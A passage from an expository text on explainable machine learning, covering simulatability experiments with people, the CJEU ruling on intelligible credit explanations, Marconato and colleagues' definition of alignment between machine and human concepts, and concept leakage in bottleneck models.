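The loan model shows the effect of such a cut. A scorecard that gives two points for high income and one each for no debt and a guarantor, and approves at three points, reproduces the model exactly. A tally that approves anyone with two of the three facts agrees with the model on seven of the eight inputs, but wrongly approves the applicant with a low income, no debt and a guarantor. "Approve if income is high" also agrees on seven of eight, but wrongly approves the applicant with a high income, a debt and no guarantor. The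 two simpler rules have the same fidelity but would mislead different people.

In *How Simple Can It Get?*, 36 people assessed the simplified versions and found them easier, but they only gave their opinions and did not use the versions to make decisions.

### Two tests of simulatability

Simulatability is a person's ability to work out what the model will output. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call a model simulatable if someone can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output. They try to make models simulatable by limiting the depth of trees and searching for short formulas, but depth and length are again stand-ins for simulatability. An experiment is needed to find out whether people can actually predict the output, and there are two standard tests.

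In *forward simulation*, a person sees a new input and predicts the output. Someone who has studied explanations of several loan decisions might have to predict the decision for (1,0,1). In *counterfactual simulation*, the person knows the output for one input and predicts the output for a changed version of that input, as in the earlier example of eagles and penguins. The tester could ask what would happen if the approved applicant (1,1,0) took on a debt (the model would refuse her) or found a guarantor (it would still approve her).

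Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how accurately each person predicted the model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, because people can guess many outputs without an explanation. They chose equal numbers of inputs that the model got right and wrong, so that people could not succeed by working out the true answer. In the forward test, they explained different inputs from those they tested people on, because many explanations reveal the output, as LIME does by displaying the predicted probability. They also required people to answer every question, since a method that explains only a few easy cases would otherwise look better than it is.

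### Experiments with people

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested short, transparent models in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York flats, most of them with help from a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and people saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. For ordinary flats, every version gave the same prediction, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the presentation.

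People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Judging by the reported test statistic, their average error was roughly 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups, which is a large effect. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, worse even than those who saw none.

Predicting the model better did not lead people to use it better. They followed the transparent two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although following either more closely would have improved their estimates. People who could see the coefficients were also worse at correcting a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, and their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price. The result held in a second experiment with 750 people. In the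 last experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual flats, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from the flat itself.

Hase and Bansal tested five methods of explaining more complex models. Thirty-two students with some training in computing or statistics predicted how neural networks would classify film reviews and people's incomes. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points (±8.8), from an average of about 71%. Explanations that compared an input with a typical example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (±8.6). Only these two of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. The experiment was too small to rule out moderate benefits from the other methods, but it provides little evidence of them.

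A model classified a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the Anchors method gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The testers then replaced several words, including "bittersweet", and asked how the model would classify the new version. The explanation did not help, because it covered only reviews containing that word. Sufficient reasons have the same limitation, since they don't specify what happens when the facts they cite change. Contrastive sets are more useful for counterfactual simulation.

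*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) recommends using no more than 32 concepts in an explanation, a frequently quoted limit. Existing methods used hundreds or even more than a thousand. The limit comes from an experiment in which 125 people marked which concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa", were present in a photograph, and chose which of four scenes the model would predict. The interface added up the scores for each scene from the concepts they marked.

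| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's output predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images only | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

With more concepts, people took longer and recognised the concepts less accurately, but they predicted the model about as accurately. The limit of 32 is therefore based on recognition and on preference, since 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Nobody had to predict the model from 64 concepts, so the experiment does not show that people fail beyond 32. The test also required little reasoning, because the interface did the arithmetic and perfect recognition would have given the right answer every time. Not all other researchers have adopted the limit, and participants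 in the human study in *Clarity* (2026) saw up to 70 concepts.

### Accuracy and confidence

Like the older experiments, most recent ones found that an explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate, but there is one clear exception.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a counterfactual test with 28 people. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead measured whether people solved problems correctly themselves. In one experiment, 27 people worked on visual puzzles and saw the AI's answer first, then an explanation. In another, separate groups of 20 answered logic questions from an American law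 school admission test and saw the AI's answer either alone or with an explanation.

| Experiment | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting GPT-4 (Hong and Roth) | 61.4% | 63.4% | rose from 3.21 to 4.38 |
| Visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | 49.8% | 48.8% | rose from 3.61 to 3.81 |
| Logic questions (Cohen and colleagues) | 48.5% | 72.5% | – |

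In Hong and Roth's human results, explanations raised accuracy by about 14 answers in 700, a gain small enough to be chance, and accuracy did not rise for two of the seven kinds of follow-up question. These results are weaker than their claim that explanations consistently improve accuracy. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also determined the answer to the follow-up question. They sometimes did harm, when someone abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail.

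The improvement on the logic questions is too large to dismiss, even with groups of 20. With explanations written by a language model, people also corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answer. Readers can check a written argument about a logic question line by line, which may be why it helped more than explanations of visual puzzles. But the result doesn't show that people understood the model better, because they can learn the answer from a good argument without learning anything about how the model reached it.

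People's beliefs about the AI may also matter. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compares three kinds of explanation for forecasts about business processes. Among people who thought the AI less accurate, average task scores rose from 2.39 to 2.84 after they saw counterfactual explanations. Among those who thought it more accurate, of the three kinds, rules left them the most confident, although their scores fell slightly. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews the wider literature and also finds mixed results, with explanations sometimes affecting people's perceptions and performance in opposite directions.

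Asking people whether an explanation is good does not measure whether it helps them. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model's outputs better after seeing explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, an increase in an explanation's rating from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in people's accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

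### Levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim's three kinds of evaluation differ in how close they come to real use: *application-grounded* (for example, loan officers reviewing real applications), *human-grounded* (lay people predicting the loan model's output) and *functionally grounded* (a computed measure, such as tree depth or a deletion score). Computed measures are quick and easy to repeat, but they don't measure whether an explanation helps anyone.

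Moshkovitz and colleagues propose connecting these levels through what they call task-grounded objective evaluation. Before relying on an automatic measure, researchers would have to show that it predicts how well people perform a stated task. They would then test whether sparsity and stability help with each task instead of assuming that they do. A bank, for instance, could give its loan officers explanations of different lengths and check whether shorter ones help them find wrongful refusals. If they do, the bank could use length to compare new methods for that job, but it would need new evidence for another job. Moshkovitz and colleagues see such measures as a cheaper complement to experiments with people.

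Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ran a test of this kind for faithfulness. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. Random ups and downs elsewhere looked similar, so people could not find the stretch without a heatmap that marked it. They shifted the heatmap so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch.

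People predicted the AI's decisions with 69.0% accuracy when the heatmaps were 100% correct, 62.5% at 85% correctness, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. Compared with the perfect heatmap, accuracy was 0.76 standard deviations lower at 70% correctness and 0.87 lower at 55%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%, so improving a method from 55% to 70% correctness would not have meaningfully helped these users. These thresholds may not apply to real models, whose explanations go wrong in ways other than a shift to one side.

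Even with a perfect heatmap, many participants predicted the AI's decisions at close to chance level, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern it used. Some who predicted its decisions well described the wrong pattern. Simulatability, the ability to predict a model's decisions, is therefore only part of understanding. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) defines understanding through six groups of abilities: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. A rejected job applicant and a developer repairing the hiring system need different abilities.

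Experiments with people are expensive, so some researchers replace the people with a model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another's outputs from inputs and explanations, and uses its success to estimate how useful the explanations would be to humans. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models in this role can score well without relying on the explanations. Their tests included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so always giving the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, a language model scored above 0.7 with no explanations or examples. It must therefore have reproduced at least 40% of the other model's mistakes by attempting the task itself.

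Hiding the names of the classes prevents this shortcut but creates another. The best "explanation" then merely revealed which hidden label stood for which class and contained nothing about how the model worked. A language model's score is also not yet a good substitute for a test with people. In Hong and Roth's results, explanations raised the accuracy of language-model judges by about 15 or 31 percentage points, depending on the judge, but raised people's accuracy by only 2. On the questions that people also answered, the judges agreed with them about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from coin tosses.

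### A legal standard of intelligibility

European law also requires an explanation to be understandable to its recipient. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the credit company to disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, and the values it had assigned to her. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), just providing an algorithm is not concise and intelligible enough, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation must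 therefore be both faithful and intelligible, and the suggested information is close to what a person needs for counterfactual simulation. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

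## Alignment between machine concepts and human words

An explanation can be faithful and short but still mislead if a word in it means one thing in the model and another to the reader, as with the "no debt" entry that covered only debts to one bank. Heatmaps avoid this problem because they don't use words, but they are often ambiguous. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes a model that labels a photograph of a red sports car "positive". A heatmap can highlight the car's pixels, but it can't show whether the model responded to a car, something red or something sporty, because the same pixels show all three. Someone who had seen only the heatmap could not predict how the model would label a red lorry or a grey sports car.

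Some explanations describe a model's behavior using concepts such as "red" and "sporty". Some post-hoc methods search a trained network's internal activity for patterns that match named concepts. A *concept bottleneck model* instead predicts named concepts first and then computes its output from them alone. In both cases, the explanation works only if "red" means the same in the model as it does to the reader. Marconato and colleagues try to define this match, which they call alignment.

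### Two observers of one world

Their framework starts with generative factors, G, which are the facts about the world that together cause an input x. If x is a photograph of a car, G includes the car's paint, the shape of its body and the light. The machine encodes x as a list of numbers, M, and a particular person encodes it as H, the concepts she has names for.

H can differ a great deal from G. A colour-blind person may be unable to distinguish two wavelengths of light that differ in the picture. Few people understand the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, but nearly everyone has a concept of redness. Marconato and colleagues treat H as understandable by definition, but only to the person it belongs to. Most patients don't understand the word "intraepithelial", so a machine concept with that meaning could be aligned with a doctor's vocabulary but not with a patient's.

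Factors can also occur together, for example because manufacturers like to paint sports cars red. Suppose half the cars in a collection are sports cars, and 80% of the sports cars but only 20% of the others are red. A machine variable that detects only whether a car is a sports car then agrees with the word "red" for 80% of the cars. Someone who compared the variable with labelled photographs might well name it "red". Repainting a red sports car blue would expose the mistake, because the variable would stay the same.

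The framework therefore relies on interventions, which set a factor to a chosen value regardless of what usually causes it. Marconato and colleagues call a set of factors disentangled if intervening on some of them does not change the others. Paint and body shape are disentangled, even though they are correlated in the collection, because repainting a car does not change its shape.

### The name transfer game

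Marconato and colleagues propose that a machine's concepts are interpretable to a person if she could match each of her own concept names to one of the machine's variables by changing one concept at a time and watching the variables. For example, she might turn a knob that changes only the colour of the object in a picture. If she can work out which variable corresponds to colour, she gives it that name.

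The game matters because a network's neurons are unlabeled. Even if neuron 56 tracks redness perfectly, nobody can use it in an explanation until someone discovers that it does. The replies to the reviewers of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* describe the game as "purely hypothetical" and do not expect people to play it in full. Researchers can instead measure alignment, a mathematical property that would let the game succeed under ideal conditions.

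### The definition

The simplest case assumes that the factors are disentangled and that the person understands some of them directly, so that those factors are her concepts. The machine's representation is aligned if every variable that appears in explanations has the form

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

Here π(j) is the one concept that belongs to machine variable j, μ_j describes how the variable depends on that concept, and N_j is independent random noise. The definition adds two conditions:

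- **D1:** As long as its own concept stays fixed, a machine variable does not change when we force any other factor to change. Every concept must also have at least one variable.
- **D2:** Averaged over the noise, a machine variable either always rises or always falls as its concept increases.

For example, let g₁ be an object's colour, from 0 for blue to 1 for red, and g₂ its shape, from 0 for round to 1 for square. Here are three ways in which a machine might compute a variable that someone wants to call "colour":

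| Colour g₁ | Shape g₂ | 2g₁ + 1 | g₁ + 0.5g₂ | Distance of g₁ from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The variable 2g₁ + 1 is aligned with colour because it rises steadily with redness and does not depend on shape. Its different scale does not affect the alignment, just as a temperature in Fahrenheit is still a temperature.

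The variable g₁ + 0.5g₂ fails D1 because it changes when the person changes either g₁ or g₂. A value of 0.7 could come from a fairly red ball or a fairly blue cube, so she cannot tell which of her concepts it matches. D1 also rules out leakage, where a machine concept carries information that its name does not cover.

The last variable, |g₁ − 0.5|, passes D1 because it depends only on colour. It fails D2 because it falls and then rises as the person turns the knob from blue to red. The display reads 0.3 for both colour 0.2 and colour 0.8, although one is mostly blue and the other mostly red.

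A variable can keep all the information about colour and still fail D2. Suppose the machine adds 2 to colours below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. No two colours share a value, so a computer could recover the colour exactly. But increasing the colour from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the variable from 2.2 to 2.4, while increasing it further to 0.8 lowers the variable to 0.8. A person could not anticipate such changes without learning the rule, and a network could shuffle the scale in far more complicated ways.

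The "no debt" entry fails D1 when judged by what the applicant means by "no debt". Suppose she owes money to another bank and moves the loan to this one. In her sense of the word, she has debt both before and after the move, but the machine's entry changes from "no debt" to "debt". Sometimes the easiest way to achieve alignment is to change the word. If the bank renamed the entry "no debt with this bank", it would match a concept that she also understands.

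### What steady movement leaves open

D2 allows a machine variable to fall as its concept rises, so 1 − g₁ is aligned with redness. This is harmless if the person has played the game and knows the direction. Anyone else would be misled by an explanation that reported "redness: 0.1" for a bright red car. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example in which a formally sound translation reverses the meanings of two concepts. The variable labelled "unum", Latin for "one", matches the English concept "zero", and "nulla" matches "one". To fix this, a person has to notice the reversal and swap the two labels.

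In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) require a model's score for a concept to change in the same direction as a person's. If enlarging an apple raises a person's score for "size", it must raise the model's score too. The amounts may differ, because units are arbitrary even among people. When nobody can enlarge the apple, they compare existing objects instead. If the person judges one object to be rounder than another, the model must also give it a higher score for roundness.

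This requirement also rules out many of the variables that D1 rules out. Suppose one object has colour 0.5 and shape 0.8, and a redder one has colour 0.6 and shape 0.2. The variable g₁ + 0.5g₂ is 0.9 for the first and 0.7 for the second, so it ranks them in the wrong order by colour. For yes-or-no concepts, however, agreement on comparisons is too weak. A variable that is 1 for red objects and 0 for others, plus a tenth of the shape value, puts every red object above every other object and so agrees with all the person's comparisons. But it also carries information about shape, which D1 forbids.

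Neither version requires a variable to be accurate or easy to read. The variable g₁ + N, where N is noise with a standard deviation of 10, satisfies both D1 and D2, although going from blue to red shifts it by only a tenth of that standard deviation. Similarly, g₁ raised to the power of 50 always rises with redness but stays below 0.01 until g₁ passes 0.9. Marconato and colleagues say that particular applications can tighten D2, and many would need to. As it stands, the definition establishes which concept a variable represents, and someone still has to check how well the variable measures it.

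### Why disentanglement is not enough

Machine-learning researchers had long hoped that disentangled representations would also be interpretable. A representation is disentangled if each machine variable carries information about at most one factor. To test a variable against a factor, researchers fix the factor by intervention, change all the other factors, and measure the largest shift this can cause in the variable's distribution. The score is the average of this largest shift over the values of the fixed factor. The representation is disentangled if every variable has a score of zero for some factor.

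Suppose the colour g₁ and the shape g₂ are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we measure movement by the change in the mean. For the variable g₁ + 0.5g₂, the mean with colour fixed is g₁ + 0.25, and forcing the shape to either extreme shifts it by 0.25. With shape fixed, forcing the colour to either extreme shifts the mean by 0.5. Neither score is zero, so the variable is not disentangled. Fixing the colour also fixes 2g₁ + 1 and |g₁ − 0.5|, so both of these variables have a score of zero.

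Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 and disentanglement are equivalent. If a variable depends on only one factor, changing the others cannot move it once we fix that factor. If it depends on two, then whichever of them we fix, the other can still move it. (Strictly, D1 also requires every concept to have a variable. Disentanglement does not, and the proof leaves this part out.)

Because the equivalence covers only D1, a disentangled representation can still violate D2, as |g₁ − 0.5| does. A variable that always equals 3 is perfectly disentangled because nothing can change it, but it is useless as a name for anything. Alignment is therefore the stronger requirement, and a high disentanglement score alone is weak evidence that people can understand a model's concepts.

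D1 may also be too strict for ordinary concepts. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) notes that disentanglement measures assume that researchers know the true factors and that each factor ideally takes up a single dimension. These assumptions suit computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, but they don't hold for complex human concepts that a model learns from natural data. If two concepts are themselves entangled, no representation can separate them cleanly.

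### Concepts that belong together

Even simple concepts can need more than one variable. A person might describe an object's position by how far right and how far up it is, while the machine stores its distance and direction from a corner. An object 3 units right and 4 units up is 5 units away, at an angle of about 53 degrees. Moving it right or up changes both the distance and the angle, so both machine variables fail D1, although together they describe the position and nothing else. Categories such as "circle", "square" and "triangle" cause a similar problem. They have no natural order, so D2 makes no sense for them, and machines usually store such a category as several yes-or-no variables.

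Marconato and colleagues therefore group variables into blocks. Each block of machine variables may depend on only one block of human concepts, but mixing within a block is allowed. They replace the requirement of steady movement with two others. The map from human block to machine block must be invertible on average, so that different positions give different machine values, and it must be *simulatable*, meaning that the person can anticipate how the machine's values will change.

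Simulatability, unlike the mathematical condition of invertibility, depends on what a particular person can follow. Marconato and colleagues think that people can follow a machine that rotates, shifts and rescales the coordinates of a position. They are more doubtful about conformal maps, which preserve angles but can distort distances. One such map turns the position (x, y) into (x² − y², 2xy), so that (3, 4) becomes (−7, 24). It is invertible as long as x and y are positive, but few people would see how −7 was calculated from 3 and 4.

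The definition depends heavily on "simulatability", which it leaves undefined. If we put all of a person's concepts into one block, the block version of D1 holds automatically. Colour and shape could then become g₁ + 0.5g₂ and g₂, an invertible pair that only the demand for simulatability could exclude. Marconato and colleagues say that concepts such as "nose shape" and "sky colour" should not share a block because the person could not work out how the machine had mixed them. That is surely right, but it is a judgement about people and does not follow from the formula.

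The paper's preprint suggests settling such questions with user studies and acknowledges that a person's understanding of a representation is hard to define uniquely. The formal definition of block alignment therefore has one part that only experiments can supply.

### Concepts that cause one another

Changing one variable can also change another. Heating a piece of metal makes it glow, so a person who raises the temperature expects the colour to change as well. She would not call a machine variable "temperature" if raising it left the machine's colour variable unchanged. The machine should therefore reproduce the relations between her concepts as well as the concepts themselves.

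Suppose the machine has one variable for the metal's temperature in Celsius, another for its temperature in Fahrenheit and a third for its colour. The duplication is harmless because the definition lets several variables share a concept, and both temperature variables can be traced back to temperature. Heating the metal changes all three variables, while painting it changes only the colour variable. If someone heats the metal and also forces its colour to a particular value, the colour variable matches the forced colour regardless of the heat.

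Marconato and colleagues prove that block alignment is enough to guarantee this pattern, even if the machine has not learned that heat affects colour. The link exists in the world and reaches the machine through the picture. Block alignment does not guarantee that the machine's internal variables influence one another in the same way, which requires what they call an aligned causal abstraction.

Checking named concepts one by one may miss conflicts between them. *Concept frustration* (2026) describes machine concepts, discovered without human labels, that cause known concepts to relate in ways that contradict human expectations. The paper suggests that adding such a concept to the vocabulary can restore consistency.

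### Reaching the person's own concepts

So far the knobs have controlled factors in the world, but Marconato and colleagues say that the same definition applies when we replace these factors with the person's own concepts H. In their framework, M and H are both effects of the input, so changing only the concept in her head would leave the photograph, and therefore M, unchanged. To change one of her concepts, a tester has to change something in the world, and there is usually more than one way to do it. An apple looks redder when it ripens and also when someone shines a red lamp on it. If a machine variable responds to ripening but not to the lamp, whether it tracks her concept of redness depends on which change the tester makes. The map from H to M averages over these possible changes, so the result also depends on how common each one is.

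A reviewer objected, on more practical grounds, that researchers usually have no access to human concepts and so cannot verify alignment. The authors replied that H contains only concepts people can put into words, so people can label examples with them. They concede that this is expensive and that most datasets lack such labels. Labels from other people cannot fully substitute, because the definition concerns one person's vocabulary. The reviewer accepted the paper but still thought it a strong claim that the mathematics captures human subjectivity. The framework leaves room for the individual in H and in the word "simulatable", but gives little detail on how to specify either for a given person.

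### Similar representations with different concepts

Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists often compare minds and machines without matching individual concepts. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys this work and defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. "Representational similarity" is a clearer name here, because two systems can agree in this sense without any machine variable having the meaning of a human word.

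Researchers often use a method called representational similarity analysis. They show a person and a machine the same images, calculate the distance between each one's responses to every pair of images, and compare the two sets of distances. If the person finds two sheep similar to each other but very different from a lorry, a machine that represents images similarly should place the sheep close together and the lorry far away. The method doesn't require matching individual variables, so neuroscientists have also used it to compare monkeys with people.

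A rotation shows how far this can be from alignment. Suppose the person represents objects by colour g₁ and shape g₂, and the machine rotates this plane by 45 degrees:

M₁ = (g₁ + g₂) / √2  M₂ = (g₂ − g₁) / √2

Rotation preserves every distance. A red ball (1, 0) and a blue cube (0, 1) are √2 apart in the person's representation, and also in the machine's rotated one, where they are at about (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). A comparison of distances would therefore give the machine a perfect score, even though each of its variables mixes colour and shape. Changing colour from 0 to 1 raises M₁ by 0.71 and lowers M₂ by 0.71, while increasing shape raises both, so neither variable could be called "colour" or "shape".

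If M₁ = 100g₁ and M₂ = g₂, by contrast, both variables are perfectly aligned, but colour dominates the machine's distances. For the four objects with colour and shape each equal to 0 or 1, the correlation between the person's distances and the machine's is 0.5, compared with 1 for the rotated machine.

Other measures of similarity would give different results for these cases. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system in which 99% of the neurons encode signal A and 1% encode signal B, and another with the proportions reversed. The two systems would score as very different under similarity analysis, but as identical under a regression that predicts one from the other. They recommend trying several measures, since each is sensitive to different features.

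The rotated machine can still be explained. Its colour information is intact, because (M₁ − M₂) / √2 equals g₁ exactly. A post-hoc method that calculates this combination and shows it to the user gives her an aligned concept, even though no single machine variable is aligned. An explanation should therefore be judged by the alignment of the concepts it presents, which may not be the model's individual neurons.

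Similarity to people can still be useful for other reasons. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), a study led by Lukas Muttenthaler that later appeared in *Nature*, used it to improve image models. People organise their knowledge from fine distinctions ("pet dog") to broad ones ("animal"), and models often miss these levels (Max Planck Society, *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*). The researchers first trained a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgements. According to Google DeepMind (2025), correcting the differences between models and people made the models more robust and better at generalising.

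These improvements in performance do not show that any variable in the models means "dog" or "animal". More similarity to people also does not always improve performance. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) reports a U-shaped relationship, in which models very similar to people and models very different from them both learned from a few examples better than those in between.

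### Alignment and faithfulness

Marconato and colleagues also separate alignment from faithfulness. When a post-hoc method extracts concepts from a model's internal state M, alignment concerns how those concepts relate to the person's vocabulary, and faithfulness concerns how they relate to M. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the model labelled the car "positive" because it was sporty, but the method gives the explanation "because it is red", using a variable that detects red exactly as the person does. The person understands this explanation, but it is false. The explanation "because neuron 56 is highly active" may be true, but the person learns nothing from it.

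An invertible translation from M to the extracted concepts loses no information, which Marconato and colleagues consider a solid basis for faithfulness. But the translation also preserves information that the model never uses, so an explanation still has to identify the concepts that affected the output.

Although the two properties are logically independent, alignment can greatly reduce the number of labelled examples needed to achieve faithfulness. Suppose a person has ten yes-or-no concepts, and the model contains all the information about them in an invertible but unaligned form. Learning the translation could take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labelled examples, one for each combination of concepts. With twenty concepts, it could take more than a million. If the model's variables are already aligned, the number grows only in proportion to the number of concepts, since one intervention per concept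 is enough to find the matching variable. These are worst-case figures, but they are a reason to build alignment into a model during training instead of looking for it afterwards.

### How much alignment an explanation needs

Perfect alignment does not guarantee that people will understand an explanation. Marconato and colleagues mention inattention, confusion and information overload as possible reasons, and they leave the design of good presentations to others.

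Alignment does not need to be perfect. People regularly communicate without fully agreeing on what their words mean, so small differences between a machine's concept and a person's may do little harm. How much difference is tolerable depends on the use. If a model's "high income" starts at £39,000 and an applicant's at £40,000, the applicant will rarely misunderstand an explanation that uses the term. But an applicant who earns £39,500 has a high income by the model's definition and not by their own, so they could completely misunderstand why the model made its decision.

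Alignment can also be required only for the concepts, or even only the values of those concepts, that appear in explanations. A model that sorts apples into ripe and unripe needs "red" to mean what people mean by it, but it may never need "blue". Marconato and colleagues suggest restricting the definition to the inputs that occur in practice. The guarantee then holds only for those inputs. If someone shows the model a blue plastic apple, the words in its explanation may not mean what people mean by them.

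## Concept leakage

Leakage is the extra information in a machine concept that D1 rules out. It is most harmful in concept bottleneck models, because their explanations rely on the assumption that the output depends only on the named concepts.

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept encoder turns an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into a score for each named concept, and the head computes the output from those scores. A user can read the scores and also correct them. If the encoder overlooks a red wing, the user sets "red wing" to 1 and the head recalculates the species. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described three ways to train the two parts:

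| Training | What the encoder learns to predict | What the head learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | the concepts | the true concepts |
| Sequential | the concepts | the encoder's scores |
| Joint | the concepts and the output | the encoder's scores |

Joint training minimises λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the output), where the developer chooses λ. With λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network whose "concepts" could represent anything. An independently trained head is not trained on the encoder's scores, so it cannot learn to use extra information in them. A sequentially trained head can learn to use this information because it is trained on those scores. Joint training also adjusts the encoder to supply extra information when doing so reduces the output error.

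### Accurate concepts with extra information

Suppose a bank trains a bottleneck model on application letters, with labels for "high income" and "no debt" but not for whether the applicant has a guarantor. The encoder gives a "no debt" score of 1 to applicants without debts, 0.4 to those with a debt and a guarantor, and 0.1 to those with a debt and no guarantor. Rounded to 0 or 1, every score is correct. If the head approves high-income applicants whose "no debt" score is above 0.25, it reproduces the loan formula exactly, even though the formula depends on guarantors and the bottleneck has no concept for them.

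The model approves a loan for an applicant with a high income, a debt and a guarantor. An auditor who sees a score of 0.4 for "no debt" and knows about her debt might correct the score to 0, and the model would then refuse her. The new decision would be wrong even though the correction was accurate, because changing the score would also erase the information it contained about her guarantor.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) describes a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model learns to encode information about spread in its "tumour grade" score, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

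*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire input and still meet the requirement.

### Leakage in bits

Marconato and colleagues define leakage by asking how much the concepts help to predict a label that should have nothing to do with them. Let M be the machine's concepts, G the factors they should not encode, and Y a label that depends only on G. Then

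leakage = max E[log q(Y | M)] − max E[log r(Y)]

where q ranges over predictors that see the concepts, r ranges over predictors that do not, and E is the average over examples. The quantity inside each average is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer. With logarithms to base 2, leakage is in bits.

For example, suppose an object is small (0) or large (1), and its position runs from 0 at the left edge of the picture to 1 at the right edge. The label records whether the object is in the right half, which is true half the time whatever its size. The machine's "size" variable is

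size + 0.01 × position

A large object at position 0.7 gets the value 1.007. Rounding this gives the correct size, and the remainder of 0.007 gives the position, so the object must be in the right half. A predictor given the variable can therefore assign the correct label a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. Without the variable, the best probability it can assign is 1/2, whose logarithm is −1. The leakage is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit, which is all the information in the label. If the machine rounded the variable before passing it on, the leakage would be zero. Both versions identify size with 100% accuracy, so a test of concept accuracy cannot detect the leakage.

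Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage lies between two limits:

I(M;Y) ≤ leakage ≤ I(G;Y)

Here, I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Both limits are 1 bit in the example. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, even the exact position would provide only 0.53 bits about the label, and leakage could not exceed that. The lower limit is exact when the encoder has no randomness, as in most bottleneck models.

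The tester has to set the positions independently of size. If large objects were usually on the right, a variable that encoded only size would help to predict the label, and the test would show a leak that did not exist. The definition therefore requires G to be set by intervention. In an earlier experiment that Marconato and colleagues use as an example, the encoder learned shape and size from pictures with the object in the centre. In the test pictures, the object was near the top-right or bottom-left corner, and the label was the nearer corner. A predictor given only "shape" and "size" could predict the label better than chance. Marconato and colleagues explain this result by saying that the encoder's concepts also encoded position near the edges, because it had not been trained on objects there.

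### What zero leakage implies

Marconato and colleagues also infer from zero leakage that the concepts contain no information about G. This step is mistaken. They cite the data-processing inequality, a theorem that information cannot increase as it passes along a chain. The concepts are connected to the label only through G, so the chain is M, G, Y, and the inequality gives

I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;G)

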